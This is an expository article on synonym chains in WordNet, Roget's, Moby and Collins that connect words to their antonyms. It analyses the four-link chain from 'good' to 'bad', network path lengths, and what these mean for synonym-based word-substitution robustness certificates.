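# Synonym chains that connect words to their antonyms, and their effect on word-substitution robustness

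## Synonyms, antonyms and paths in a word network

A synonym chain is a sequence of words in which each word is a synonym of the one before it, according to some dictionary, thesaurus or database. Some chains end at the opposite of their first word. For example, in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, four steps lead from "good" to "bad". These chains matter because a lot of software reuses synonym lists. Some programs collect positive and negative words by looking up synonyms, and then the synonyms of those synonyms. Researchers also test text classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews) by swapping words for synonyms and checking whether the classification changes. Both uses assume that a listed synonym has roughly the same meaning as the original word. Whether this still holds after a second or third replacement depends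 on what synonymy is and how a list of synonyms becomes a network.

### Words and their senses

Under the strictest definition of synonymy, usually credited to Leibniz, two expressions are synonyms only if swapping one for the other never changes the truth of any sentence. Almost no pair of words meets this standard, so Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, described a weaker version in which two expressions are synonyms relative to a context. For example, "plank" can usually replace "board" when the subject is carpentry, but hardly ever when "board" means a group of company directors. They added that synonymy is one end of a continuum of similarity in meaning.

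WordNet's compilers used a practical test for synonymy, which Brian Hayes described in American Scientist's *The Web of Words* (1999). Two words count as synonyms if there is some class of sentences in which one can replace the other without substantially altering the meaning. "Yell", "shout" and "holler" pass despite their differences in nuance. Different pairs may pass in different classes of sentences. In Hayes's example, the adjective "light" is close to "weightless" when it describes a load and close to "pale" when it describes a colour, but "weightless" and "pale" are not synonyms. Synonymy between words is therefore not transitive. A first word can be a synonym of a second, and the second of a third, even when the first and third are unrelated in meaning.

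The problem disappears when we speak of word senses, the separate meanings of a word, instead of words. Miller and colleagues pictured the vocabulary as a table with a column for every written word, a row for every meaning, and a mark wherever a word can express a meaning. A word with several senses has several marks in its column, and synonyms have marks in the same row. WordNet's basic unit, the synset, is one row of this table, a set of words that share a sense. For someone who knows English, {board, plank} is enough to identify the piece of lumber, and {board, committee} the group of people. Each sense of a word belongs to a different synset, according to *wngloss*, the glossary in WordNet's reference manual.

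In the 1993 description, WordNet had about 95,600 words and phrases in some 70,100 synsets. Its current descendant, Open English Wordnet, has 135,969 words and 107,519 synsets in the core of its 2025 edition. Some synsets have also changed. Open English Wordnet still has {board, plank}, but "board" in the sense of a supervisory committee is now the only word in its synset.

Synsets are also narrower than the entries of an ordinary thesaurus. Open English Wordnet gives "light" 25 senses as an adjective, and in 14 of them "light" is the only member of the synset. Neither of Hayes's two near-synonyms, "weightless" and "pale", shares a synset with "light". "Weightless" is alone in its synset, and "light" appears only in the definition. In Sanat's *WordNet*, a copy on a Finnish dictionary site, "pale" is linked to {light, light-colored} by a looser relation labelled "similar to". Whether a network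 links "light" to "pale" therefore depends on the source and on which of its relations the builder counts as synonymy.

### Opposites

Paradis, Willners and Jones (2009), in *Good and bad opposites*, described antonyms as both minimally and maximally different, because they belong to the same conceptual domain but denote opposite poles of it. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature, so a sentence that can contain one can usually contain the other.

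WordNet's compilers had planned to record every relation as a pointer between synsets, that is, between meanings, but antonymy did not fit this plan. English speakers accept "rise" and "fall" as antonyms, and "ascend" and "descend", but they hesitate over "rise" and "descend", although the meanings are just as opposed. Similarly, "heavy" pairs with "light" and "weighty" perhaps with "weightless", but "heavy" and "weightless" sound odd as a pair. Miller and colleagues concluded that antonymy holds between particular words, so the database had to store it as a relation between words.

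WordNet groups adjectives in clusters around pairs of direct antonyms. Each member of a pair belongs to a head synset, which is linked to satellite synsets with similar meanings. Its glossary compares the arrangement to two wheels, with the heads as hubs, the satellites as spokes and antonymy as the axle. "Moist" has no direct antonym, but it is a satellite of "wet", whose direct antonym is "dry", so "dry" is the indirect antonym of "moist". A few words don't fit this scheme. The compilers found no satisfactory opposite for "angry", for example, so they created an artificial head, "not angry", to complete the pair.

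Paradis and colleagues objected to the sharp line between direct and indirect antonyms. They argued that opposition is based on concepts and depends on context, and that speakers treat a small core of pairs as fixed opposites, while the rest form a long continuum of weaker pairs. They based part of their argument on an earlier experiment by Murphy and Andrew, in which people gave different antonyms for an adjective depending on the noun beside it. For example, the opposite of "fresh" is different for bread than for a shirt. Miller and colleagues accepted this observation and took it as a sign that "fresh" has several senses.

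The database stores antonym pointers separately from synset membership. This matters for synonym chains because if someone extracts only the synonyms, nothing in the resulting data marks words such as "good" and "bad" as opposites.

### From synsets to a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a collection of nodes with links between some pairs of them. In a synonym graph, the nodes are words, and a link connects each pair that some source lists as synonyms. A reader who looks up one synonym after another in a dictionary follows a path through such a graph. Hayes, in American Scientist, followed one dictionary from "elegant" to "delicate", "dainty", "exquisite" and back to "elegant".

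In *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives*, Kamps, Marx and colleagues built their graph from WordNet by linking any two words that share at least one synset. Each synset therefore forms a clique, in which every word is linked to every other. A synset of n words supplies n(n − 1)/2 links.

Two synsets from Open English Wordnet show the effect. The set {light, wakeful} describes sleep that is easily disturbed, as in "a light sleeper". The set {light, scant, short} means less than the full amount, as in "a light pound" or "short weight". The first synset gives one link between words and the second gives three. "Light" has a different sense in each synset, but it becomes a single node that joins the two groups. The word "weightless" is alone in its synset, so it has no links in the graph.

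| Word | One-hop neighbours | Two-hop neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| wakeful | light | scant, short |
| light | wakeful, scant, short | none |
| scant | light, short | wakeful |
| short | light, scant | wakeful |
| weightless | none | none |

One-hop neighbours share a link with the starting word. Two-hop neighbours are the neighbours of those neighbours; the table leaves out the starting word and any word already reached in one hop. Path length is the number of links, not words, on the shortest chain between two words. The chains "wakeful, light, short" and "good, right, proper" each contain three words and have length 2. Kamps and Marx took the second example from WordNet in *Words with Attitude*. If no chain joins two words, as with "light" and "weightless" here, Kamps and colleagues set their distance to infinity.

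A connected component is a set of words in which a chain connects every word to every other, and no chain leads to a word outside the set. The toy graph has two components: the four words from "wakeful" to "short", and "weightless" by itself. The transitive closure of a graph links any two words connected by a chain, however long. In the toy graph, it adds the pairs wakeful–scant and wakeful–short, so all six possible pairs among the four words count as synonyms. In any synonym graph, the transitive closure makes all the words in each component synonyms of one another.

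Taking the transitive closure of the synonym relation could go wrong on a full vocabulary. Kamps and Marx found path lengths with a script that starts from one word, collects its synonyms, then collects their synonyms, discarding any word it has already met, and continues until it finds no new words. Kamps and colleagues found a component of 5,427 adjectives, a quarter of all the adjectives in their version of WordNet, while the next largest adjective component had 30 words. The transitive closure would make all 5,427 adjectives synonyms of one another.

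These figures depend on how the graph is built. Kamps and colleagues kept nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in separate graphs. Strori, Bombaci and Bingol (2007), in *Cross Comparison of Synonym Graphs in A Multi Linguistic Context*, gave each English word one node, so a word that is both a noun and a verb could appear in chains of either kind. Their largest component had 26,095 words. The longest shortest path in their English graph, from "elating" to "well timed", had 30 links. They stated that they did not filter by sense, and that following links in the network can therefore often lead to a word with a different meaning.

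### How a chain can lose meaning

Drift is the loss of the starting word's meaning as a synonym chain gets longer. Kamps and Marx remarked that in WordNet the similarity "waters down remarkably quick". Drift has at least two possible causes.

One way a chain loses meaning is through a sense switch, where it enters a word by one sense and leaves by another. The path from "wakeful" to "short", for example, enters "light" by the sense used for sleep and leaves by the sense used for weights. Both links are correct. The meaning is lost because the graph has merged into one node two senses that the synsets kept apart.

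The other is gradual change along one scale. Suppose a thesaurus listed "warm" under "hot", "tepid" under "warm", "cool" under "tepid" and "cold" under "cool". Each entry would be defensible or nearly so, and every word would refer to temperature, but four steps would lead from "hot" to "cold". Miller and colleagues drew up such scales for a handful of attributes; the one for warmth runs from "torrid" to "frigid". They estimated that at most 2% of WordNet's more than 2,500 adjective clusters could be ordered this way, and they left gradation out of the database. Complete scales therefore seem rare, but a chain needs only a few neighbouring words on a scale.

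On a shortest path through a graph built strictly from synsets, the chain changes synset, and so formally switches sense, at every intermediate word. If it entered and left a word by the same synset, the words on either side would already be linked, and the chain could skip the word between them. But synsets divide meaning finely, and two senses of a word may be far apart or nearly the same. Open English Wordnet has one sense of "light" for low intensity ("a light breeze") and another for small degree or quantity ("light snow was falling"). A series of changes this small would be hard to distinguish from a gradual shift along a scale. Thesauruses that do not separate senses make the distinction even harder. Only following a particular chain word by word can show whether it reaches the antonym through distinct switches of sense or a gradual shift.

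### Substitution attacks and certificates

Suppose a classifier labels "a good film" as positive. A word-substitution attack replaces words with similar ones to find a sentence that should mean the same but gets a different label. Each word has a substitution set, which contains the word itself and everything the attacker may replace it with. If the set for "good" is {good, great, fine}, the set for "film" is {film, movie} and "a" must stay, the attacker can choose among 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 sentences. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives all six the same label. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, defined the allowed sentences as every combination of allowed words, as did *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*. Some certificates,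 such as the one in *CluCERT* (2025), are instead defined by the number of words that may change. With six sentences, one could run the classifier on each, but the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ combinations, so they calculated a bound that holds for all combinations at once. Such a bound can be too loose to prove anything even when no attack would succeed. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate exists, can therefore underestimate robustness to these substitutions. A certificate covers only sentences built from the original words' substitution sets. If "grand" is in the set for "great" but not in the set for "good", a certificate for "a good film" does not cover "a grand film".

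## Synonym chains between opposites in dictionaries and thesauri

### Chains built by hand

Dmitri Borgmann, who wrote books about word games, printed two synonym chains between opposites in *Beyond Language* in 1967. The first goes from "black" to "white":

black, dark, obscure, hidden, concealed, snug, comfortable, easy, simple, pure, white

The second chain goes from "ugly" to "beautiful" through "offensive", "insulting", "insolent", "proud", "lordly", "stately", "grand" and "gorgeous". The first chain has 10 links and the second has 9.

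Borgmann named no source for the links except "dictionary investigation". Eckler (1988), in *Websterian Synonym Chains*, looked for the links of the first chain in the Second and Third Editions of Merriam-Webster's large dictionary and found that neither edition had all of them. The Third does not give "black" and "dark" as synonyms, or "snug" and "concealed", or "pure" and "white". The Second has those pairs but lacks "pure" and "simple", "simple" and "easy", and "easy" and "comfortable", although it equates the nouns "ease" and "comfort". A reader would have to use the Second Edition from "black" to "comfortable", the Third from "comfortable" to "pure", and the Second again from "pure" to "white". Merging two lists of synonyms can therefore create chains that neither list contains.

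The two chains drift from their original meanings in different ways. The first clearly changes meaning at words with more than one sense. "Snug" can describe a well-concealed hiding place or a comfortable room, and "simple" links "easy" to "pure" in the same way. The second has a long middle stretch, from "insolent" through "proud" and "lordly" to "stately" and "grand", where the words shift from insulting to complimentary with no obvious break. All these words describe people who hold themselves above others, or their bearing, and only the speaker's approval changes.

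Sparck Jones (1967), in *Dictionary Circles*, considered chains of word senses in which each defines the next, and circles in which such a chain returns to its start. Edmundson and Epstein (1969), in *Computer-Aided Research on Synonymy and Antonymy*, fed selected entries from Webster's New Dictionary of Synonyms into a computer. In their printout, "simple" has four senses, with the synonyms "pure" and "absolute" in one, "easy" and "light" in another, "natural" and "naive" in a third, and "foolish" and "silly" in the fourth.

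Edmundson and Epstein treated synonymy as a relation between two words in a particular sense, and wrote down axioms for it. Four of the axioms are enough to show that a chain which keeps to one sense can never reach an opposite:

- If x is a synonym of y, then y is a synonym of x.
- If x is a synonym of y and y of z, then x is a synonym of z.
- No word is its own antonym.
- If x is an antonym of y and y is a synonym of z, then x is an antonym of z.

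Suppose a chain of synonyms, all in one sense, led from "good" to its antonym "bad". The second axiom would make "good" a synonym of "bad", and the first would then make "bad" a synonym of "good". Since "good" is an antonym of "bad", the fourth axiom would make "good" an antonym of itself, which the third forbids.

The proof holds only if its axioms do, and the second axiom is the weak one because it fails for gradual scales, such as the one from "hot" to "cold". Edmundson and Epstein wrote their programs to test how far a real dictionary obeyed the axioms, and the results varied. "Pure", "simple" and "absolute" were synonyms of one another in one sense. But "aft", "astern", "abaft", "after" and "behind" fell into two groups, although a reader might have expected one.

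### Chains built by computer

In August 1987, Dewdney discussed synonym chains between opposites in "Word ladders and a tower of Babel lead to computational heights defying assault", an installment of his Scientific American column, *Computer Recreations*. According to Eckler's account of the column, Ron Hardin, a research scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, had used a computer to construct several thousand synonym chains from The New Collins Thesaurus. The ten examples in the column took four to seven steps, but the "great majority" of Hardin's chains supposedly took no more than three.

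These are much shorter than Borgmann's, and Eckler suspected that Collins had a looser idea of a synonym than Webster's. The publisher's rule supports this. *A Tool for Investigating the Synonymy Relation in a Sense Disambiguated Thesaurus* (Chodorow, Ravin and Sachar, 1988) quotes the editors as admitting a synonym only if it was fully substitutable for the headword "in a sensible English sentence". One sentence is enough to satisfy this rule, so two words that can replace each other only in a single, rather special context qualify as easily as two that can do so almost everywhere.

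### One-way and two-way synonyms

For a stricter test, Eckler took all his links from one dictionary, the ninth edition of Merriam-Webster's Collegiate, and used only adjectives that had main entries. He also wanted two chains for every pair of opposites, one in each direction, because a dictionary may list one word under another without doing the reverse. Webster's Second Edition, for example, lists "dark" under "black" but not "black" under "dark".

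The Collegiate has two kinds of synonyms. Some entries end with the label "syn" and either a group of words or a pointer to the entry that discusses the group. These synonyms are always two-way, meaning that each word's entry leads to the other. The second kind are cross-references, printed in small capitals within definitions, and most of these are one-way. Eckler marked the two kinds differently in his chains, so readers can count them.

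| From | To | Links | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| false | true | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| bad | good | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| good | bad | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| light | dark | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| dark | light | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The chain from "bad" to "good" shows how one-way links affect the return journey:

bad, poor, mean, penurious, stingy, close, secret, furtive, sly, cunning, clever, good

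The chain from "bad" to "good" switches sense at "mean", which can describe poor quality or a dislike of spending money, and again at "close", which can describe a miser or someone who keeps secrets. Its last five links, from "secret" to "good", are all two-way, so the chain from "good" to "bad" starts with the same links in reverse. But the link from "close" to "secret" is one-way, so the return chain cannot continue to "close" and "stingy". Instead, it goes from "secret" to "ticklish", "critical", "acute", "sharp", "harsh" and "rough", turns to manners with "indelicate", "indecorous" and "improper", and then passes through "incorrect", "wrong", "sinful", "wicked" and "evil" to "bad". The return chain therefore takes 15 links from "secret" to "bad", while the outward chain takes six from "bad" to "secret".

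A one-way synonym is an arrow in a graph, so the distance between two words can depend on which word the chain starts from. Most of the later studies ignore direction and count two words as linked if either lists the other. Under that rule, Eckler's 11-link chain would work in both directions, and "good" and "bad" would be at most 11 links apart.

The figures 11 and 20 are also only upper limits. Eckler asked whether shorter chains existed in the Collegiate and suggested using a computer to find out. He also asked whether opposites could ever be joined by two-way links alone, since each of his six chains needs at least two one-way links. They can in WordNet, where links between members of a synset are always two-way and a chain of four connects "good" and "bad".

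It is unclear whether one-way links reflect anything about meaning. Chodorow and colleagues argued that synonymy as Collins defined it should be symmetric: if one word can replace another in a sentence, the second can replace the first in that same sentence. But 62% of the links in Collins were one-way. For example, the entry for "part" included "department", but the entry for "department" did not include "part".

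Some return links were missing because the synonym had no entry of its own. This was true of 23% of all synonyms in the thesaurus, which were phrases or rare and colloquial words, such as "digs" for "quarters". Chodorow and colleagues examined the other one-way links in a sample of fifty entries. About 68% appeared to be oversights, such as listing "throng" under "assembly" but not "assembly" under "throng". Another 6% came from inconsistent vocabulary, such as a plural in one entry and a singular in another. A program that treats these kinds of links as two-way mostly repairs the editors' omissions.

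The remaining quarter are of two kinds. In 18% of the cases, one word was a more general term for the other, as "book" is for "manual". In 8%, a main sense of one word matched a marginal sense of the other, as when "say" has "add" as a synonym because of sentences like "he added that he would come". If links of the first kind are made two-way, a chain can drift through them as well as through sense switches and gradual change along a scale. For example, it can go from "manual" to "book" and then to some other kind of book.

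Like symmetry, transitivity often failed in Collins. The thesaurus listed "piece" under "part" and "chunk" under "piece", but not "chunk" under "part", and at least 65% of the links were non-transitive in this way. Chodorow and colleagues looked for groups in which every word was a synonym of every other and of nothing outside the group. They found 27 in a thesaurus of 16,794 entries. All were pairs, such as "cemetery" and "necropolis", except for one group of three, "triad", "trinity" and "trio".

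### How much of the vocabulary hangs together

Eckler imagined a network of all the synonyms in a dictionary and wondered which two words in it were farthest apart. Wolfram's *The Distance between "Zero" and "Hero"* (2011) answered this for the dictionary data built into Mathematica, the company's mathematical software. Its program removed phrases, pooled the synonyms for all of a word's senses, and treated every link as two-way. Most words fell into small clusters, many of only two or three words, but the largest cluster had just under 20,000 words and the next largest had 37.

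The greatest distance between two words in the large component was 24 links. Pairs that far apart included "dejectedness" and "expiate", and "mulishness" and "heterosexuality". None of these pairs are opposites. The words are mostly uncommon and sit at the edges of the network, where they have few synonyms and are several links away from its better-connected parts.

This greatest distance is called the diameter of the component. Strori and colleagues found a diameter of 30 in their English WordNet graph and 32 in the Turkish one, between *çoğalmak* and *yol katetmek*. The Turkish graph had 15,491 words, against 125,207 in the English one, and no dominant component, as its three largest had 420, 152 and 113 words. A path of 32 links in a component of at most 420 words must run through a sparsely connected part of the network. Diameter is therefore a poor measure of how many words a chain can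 reach, or of the distance between common words.

The centre of the large English component gives a better idea of ordinary distances. "Get", "make", "go", "take" and "run" were each fewer than five links, on average, from the other words in it. All five were also among the twenty words with the most synonyms, with counts from 54 for "go" to 70 for "get".

A single dominant component is common in these studies, but it does not always contain most of the words. Strori and colleagues' English component held only about a fifth of the words in their graph. In *Topological properties and organizing principles of semantic networks*, Budel, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied ConceptNet, a large database of words and general knowledge, and described its English synonym network as largely disconnected. The largest components of this network and three networks for other relations held between 22% and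 65% of the nodes. When they rewired the links at random but kept each word's number of links the same, the synonym network became better connected. This would be expected if synonyms cluster, because a link between two words that already share a synonym adds no new words to the component.

The New Collins Thesaurus was at the other extreme. Chodorow and colleagues started from the noun "house" and followed links in both directions until no new words turned up. By the eleventh round they had reached 89% of the nouns in the thesaurus.

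### How fast the neighbourhood grows

A program that looks up synonyms of synonyms will rarely run for eleven rounds, so the first few matter most. In *Topology of the conceptual network of language*, Motter, de Moura and colleagues (2002) counted the words reached this way in the Moby thesaurus, a free electronic thesaurus whose entries average more than 100 words. They kept only the 30,244 words that had their own entries and linked two words if either was in the other's entry. Each word had about 60 links on average. The table shows how many new words each step adds, averaged over all starting words.

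| Steps from the starting word | New words | Share of the network | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2,961 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 19,762 | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| 4 | 7,205 | 23.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 222 | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| 6 or more | 33 | 0.1% | 100% |

The second step brings in nearly 50 times as many words as the first and already covers a tenth of the vocabulary. The third step covers most of the rest, and growth then has to stop because few words remain. Motter and colleagues calculated an average path length (the average number of links between two words) of 3.16. Multiplying the number of words in each row of the table by their number of steps, adding the products, and dividing by the total number of words reached gives 3.15, which agrees apart from rounding.

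If two words in Moby are about three links apart on average, we would expect a three-link chain between a word and its opposite even if the two were unrelated. Such a chain therefore reflects the structure of the thesaurus more than any relation between the two words.

An experiment by Kaygun, in *Sentiment analysis using word distances*, shows how uninformative thesaurus distances can be. Kaygun hoped that the number of links from a word to "fear" or "anger" in the Moby thesaurus would measure how much of that emotion the word carried. But 194 of the 198 distances are 2 or 3, across 22 words, such as "death", "cat" and "kale", and nine emotion words. "Beauty" and "ugly" are both three links from "disgust", and "child" is three links from all nine emotions.

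Wolfram's *Synonyms and Antonyms* describes the same growth in a test that starts from the eight longest words of the Gettysburg Address and repeatedly looks up synonyms. The number of words grows exponentially at first, then levels off near the size of the dictionary. The accompanying note adds that the search will eventually include antonyms of the starting word. An antonym is certain to be reached if it belongs to the same component as the starting word.

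### Why looser thesauri give shorter chains

A simple estimate accounts for most of the difference between Borgmann's ten links and Hardin's three. Suppose that every word has k links and that the links go to random words. One step from the starting word then reaches about k words, two steps reach about k², and n steps reach about kⁿ. The search will have covered a network of N words when kⁿ is about N. The typical distance L is therefore

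L ≈ ln N / ln k

For the Moby network, with N = 30,244 and k = 59.9, this gives an estimate of 2.5, which Motter and colleagues used as a baseline for their measured distance of 3.16. The real distance is longer because synonyms cluster. In Moby, two words with a common neighbour are themselves linked 53% of the time, compared with 0.2% in a random network of the same size. Many links therefore lead back to words the search has already found.

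The number of links per word matters far more in this formula than vocabulary size. With 60 links per word, doubling the vocabulary adds only about a sixth of a step. The New Collins Thesaurus had about 17 synonyms per entry, which gives a distance of roughly 3.4 steps, not far from the lengths Eckler repeated for Hardin's chains.

Gorman and Curran (2007) compared three sources in *The Topology of Synonymy and Homonymy Networks*. They kept each part of speech separate, treated links as two-way and measured the largest connected component. Their figures for adjectives are the most relevant to opposites such as "good" and "bad".

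| Source | Adjectives | Links per word | Average path length | Estimated diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet 2.1 | 4,786 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 26.4 |
| Roget's Thesaurus, 1911 | 6,327 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 17 |
| Moby thesaurus | 16,784 | 39.3 | 3.4 | 9.3 |

The diameters are averages over samples of 100 starting words, so the true values may be higher. Moby has by far the most adjectives and also the shortest paths, as expected from the formula.

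The three sources differ in more than their looseness, however, so this comparison alone cannot separate the causes. Gorman and Curran also made a cleaner comparison within Roget's alone, which sorts nouns into small groups of synonyms, related groups into paragraphs, and paragraphs into categories. When they linked only words in the same small group, the average path between nouns had 6.5 links. Linking all the words in a paragraph reduced the average to 4.3, and linking all the words in a category reduced it to 2.9. The number of links per word rose from 9 to 27 and then to 140. The paths became shorter even though the component nearly doubled, from 15,517 nouns to 29,431.

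Path lengths from different sources are therefore hard to compare. A three-link chain in a loose thesaurus may rest on less careful judgements than an 11-link chain in Eckler's dictionary. The number of words within a fixed limit also varies widely by source. A limit of two steps lets in about 3,000 words in Moby, but would usually let in far fewer in WordNet, where an adjective in the largest component has about five links.

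### Words with many senses as shortcuts

The formula treats all links alike, but some words shorten the paths more than others. Motter and colleagues give the example of "nature", which is linked to both "universe" and "character", so these two very different words are only two links apart. Any word in the network is at most five links from "nature". Wolfram|Alpha's *Yes, That's Dumb* (2009) gives another example, a chain from "dumb" to "dim" to "black". Each link is reasonable, but the first uses "dim" for a lack of intelligence and the second for a lack of light. The post attributes this to looking up synonyms "just as words", without regard to their senses.

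Motter and colleagues thought such words caused the short paths in their network, but they did not remove the words to check. Sigman and Cecchi (2002), in *Global organization of the lexicon*, came closer to testing this. They made each of the 66,025 noun meanings in WordNet a separate node and linked each meaning to the more general one above it, as "oak" is linked to "tree". In this network the typical distance between two meanings was 11.9 links. When they also linked any two meanings that share a word, such as the piece of wood and the committee both called a "board", the typical distance fell to 7.4.

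Any extra links would cause some of that drop, so Sigman and Cecchi also tried adding the same number of links at random. These shortened the distances about as much as the links between meanings of the same word did. With the same-word links in place, the busiest meanings in the network were those of "head", "line" and "point", which each have between 24 and about 30 noun meanings.

The nodes of this graph are meanings, and most of its original links lead from specific meanings to more general ones, so it is not a synonym graph. Words with several senses are even more important in a graph built strictly from synsets, because only they connect one synset to another.

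One possible solution is to label the senses, so that a program could follow only the synonyms of "dim" in the sense of unintelligent and never reach "black". Chodorow and colleagues tried this with the New Collins Thesaurus, which divided each headword into numbered senses but did not specify which sense of a synonym was meant. Their program worked this out by comparing synonym lists. For example, it matched the second sense of "dense" with the first sense of "dull" because both had "stupid" as a synonym. The method assigned a sense to about 81% of the synonyms that had entries of their own.

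They then repeated the search from "house", starting only from its dwelling sense and following only numbered senses. The search still reached 85% of the noun senses in the thesaurus, compared with 89% of the nouns before. Chodorow and colleagues attributed this to the thesaurus's numbered senses, which often mixed different meanings. One sense of "building", for example, combined the act of building with the thing built and its design, so a chain could move between these meanings without changing its sense number. When they ignored links between senses that shared only one synonym, the figure fell to 76%.

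Checking each new word sense against the starting word did work. Before accepting a sense, the program compared its synonyms with the one-hop and two-hop neighbours of "house", and rejected the sense unless at least two of them matched. With this check, the search stopped after four rounds with 173 noun senses, or 1.4% of the total. It rejected "skeleton", "physique" and "organization" and kept "residence", "lodging" and "apartment", but it also kept "environment" and "scene", each three steps from "house".

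## From "good" to "bad" in four steps in WordNet

WordNet's synsets are narrower than the numbered senses of the New Collins Thesaurus, and each synset has a gloss, a short definition that often comes with example phrases. A reader can therefore look up the meaning shared by the two words in each link of a WordNet chain.

Kamps and Marx found the chain from "good" to "bad" while looking for a way to measure the attitude a text expresses. They started from work by the psychologist Charles Osgood and several collaborators, who had asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as "serious" and "humorous". In a 1957 book, Osgood's group concluded that three factors explained most of the variance in these ratings. Evaluation, which runs from good to bad, had the most weight. The others were potency, from strong to weak, and activity, from active to passive. Kamps and Marx hoped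 to measure a word's evaluation by counting the links between it and "good" in WordNet.

### Three measured distances

The graph contained the 21,365 adjectives of WordNet 1.7. The path length between two words, d, behaves like a distance. It is zero only between a word and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third word never makes it shorter.

The distances from "good" looked reasonable for "proper" (two links), "neat" (three) and "noble" (four). But "bad" was also four links away, through "sound", "heavy" and "big", so it counted as equally good as "noble" on this measure.

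Kamps and Marx also measured the distance between the opposites for Osgood's other two factors. "Strong" and "weak" were six links apart, and "active" and "passive" were twelve. WordNet records all three pairs as antonyms, and all six words are in the same large component.

The chain Kamps and Marx printed is probably not the only one of its length. In *Visualizing WordNet Structure*, Kamps explained that whenever the search scripts reached a new word, they recorded one word that had led there and ignored any other route of the same length. Kamps and Marx mention "several paths of length 5" between "good" and "bad". They had just called their own five-word chain "5-long", so they most likely meant other chains with four links. They took the existence of several paths as a sign that the short distance was not due to an error in the database. That seems right, unless all the chains run through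 the same faulty synset.

### The chain link by link

Kamps and Marx printed the words of the chain without the synsets behind them, so the glosses in this table come from later copies of the database.

| Link | Synset | Gloss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| good–sound | good, sound | in excellent physical condition | "good teeth", "a sound mind in a sound body" |
| sound–heavy | heavy, profound, sound, wakeless | (of sleep) deep and complete | "a sound sleeper", "a heavy sleep" |
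| heavy–big | big, enceinte, expectant, gravid, great, large, heavy, with child | in an advanced stage of pregnancy | "was big with child" |
| big–bad | big, bad | very intense | "in a big rage", "a bad headache" |

The first three rows are from the 2024 edition of Open English Wordnet, which has separate entries for physical condition, sleep and pregnancy. The same three synsets are in WordNet 3.0, published in 2006, as Infoplease's *Synonyms of sound* and *Synonyms of enceinte* show. The fourth synset appears in two websites' copies of WordNet's data, SABDA's *Word Study* and HyperDic's *big*. So three of the four links remain in a recent release, and the whole chain does too if {big, bad} is still there. Even then, the distance could now be less than four, because a new synset may have created a shorter route.

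Each link is defensible when the words describe the right thing. The trouble starts when someone follows the chain while still talking about the same thing. Take the phrase "good teeth", from the first gloss, and replace the adjective one step at a time:

good teeth, sound teeth, heavy teeth, big teeth, bad teeth

"Sound teeth" means the same as "good teeth". "Heavy teeth" is odd, because "heavy" can replace "sound" only when it describes sleep. "Big teeth" is ordinary English, but it describes size. "Bad teeth" means the opposite of "good teeth". The chain reached "bad" through its sense in "a bad headache", but readers choose a sense that suits the noun, and for teeth they read "bad" as "decayed".

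The chain therefore starts and ends with senses of "good" and "bad" that are not opposites. WordNet's antonym pointer connects the two words as general terms of approval and disapproval. The "good" of "good teeth" is in a satellite synset of "healthy", and Infoplease's copy gives its opposite as "unhealthy". SABDA lists the "very intense" sense of "bad" separately from the main sense, "having undesirable or negative qualities". A chain from general approval to general disapproval would have to change sense at both end words as well as at the three words between them.

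The chain also doesn't need the pregnancy sense. HyperDic lists another synset, glossed "prodigious", that contains only "big" and "heavy". A synonym graph records that two words share a synset but not which one, or how many, so "heavy" and "big" would stay linked if the compilers deleted either synset. The chain looks less abrupt with the second synset, because "prodigious" is close in meaning to "very intense" and "in an advanced stage of pregnancy" is not.

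The graph also omits a restriction on the pregnancy synset. Infoplease's copy marks "big", "heavy" and the other common words in it as predicate adjectives, meaning they have this sense after a verb but not before a noun. For example, "heavy" refers to pregnancy in "She was heavy with child" but not in "a heavy woman". A program that uses only the link between two words would swap them in either position.

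### Why a WordNet chain has to switch senses

This chain changes sense three times. Any chain that leaves its first synset must change sense at least once because of the way WordNet stores meanings.

Each sense of a word belongs to exactly one synset, and two senses are synonymous when they belong to the same one. Synonymy between senses is therefore transitive, because if sense a is synonymous with sense b, and b with sense c, all three must be in b's only synset. Edmundson and Epstein had to assume transitivity as an axiom and then check whether their dictionary satisfied it, but in WordNet it holds by construction. A graph that linked synonymous senses would have no path from one synset to another. A synonym chain can leave a synset only through a word that has another sense in a different synset.

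A shortest path switches sense at every word between its two ends, since it could otherwise skip that word. For the same reason, it never returns to an earlier synset. Each word between the ends must therefore have at least two senses, and a shortest path of n links runs through n different synsets and switches sense n − 1 times. There are three switches between "good" and "bad", five between "strong" and "weak", and eleven between "active" and "passive".

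By contrast, no word changes its meaning in the gradual chain "hot", "warm", "tepid", "cool", "cold". "Warm" refers to the same temperature whether we compare it with "hot" or with "tepid".

WordNet cannot store this chain as it is. If the compilers put "hot", "warm" and "tepid" in one synset, they would make "hot" and "tepid" synonyms, and continuing this way would put all five words together. If they made {hot, warm} and {warm, tepid} separate synsets, they would give "warm" two senses. They did neither, and instead grouped the words around "hot" and "cold", as American Scientist describes.

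Labelling senses would keep a program from drifting from "good" to "heavy", but not from "hot" to "cold" along a scale. To prevent the second kind of drift, the program would have to limit the number of steps or compare each new word with the first one, as Chodorow and colleagues did with "house".

### How far any word can be from "good" without being near "bad"

The four links between "good" and "bad" also affect every other word in the component. From any word w, one way to get to "bad" is to go to "good" first and then follow the chain. The shortest path to "bad" cannot be longer than this detour:

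d(w, bad) ≤ d(w, good) + 4

The same argument works with "good" and "bad" swapped, so a word's distances to the two never differ by more than four. This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. A word ten links from "good" is between six and fourteen links from "bad". Kamps and Marx concluded that they had to "seriously question" whether closeness to "good" measured goodness at all.

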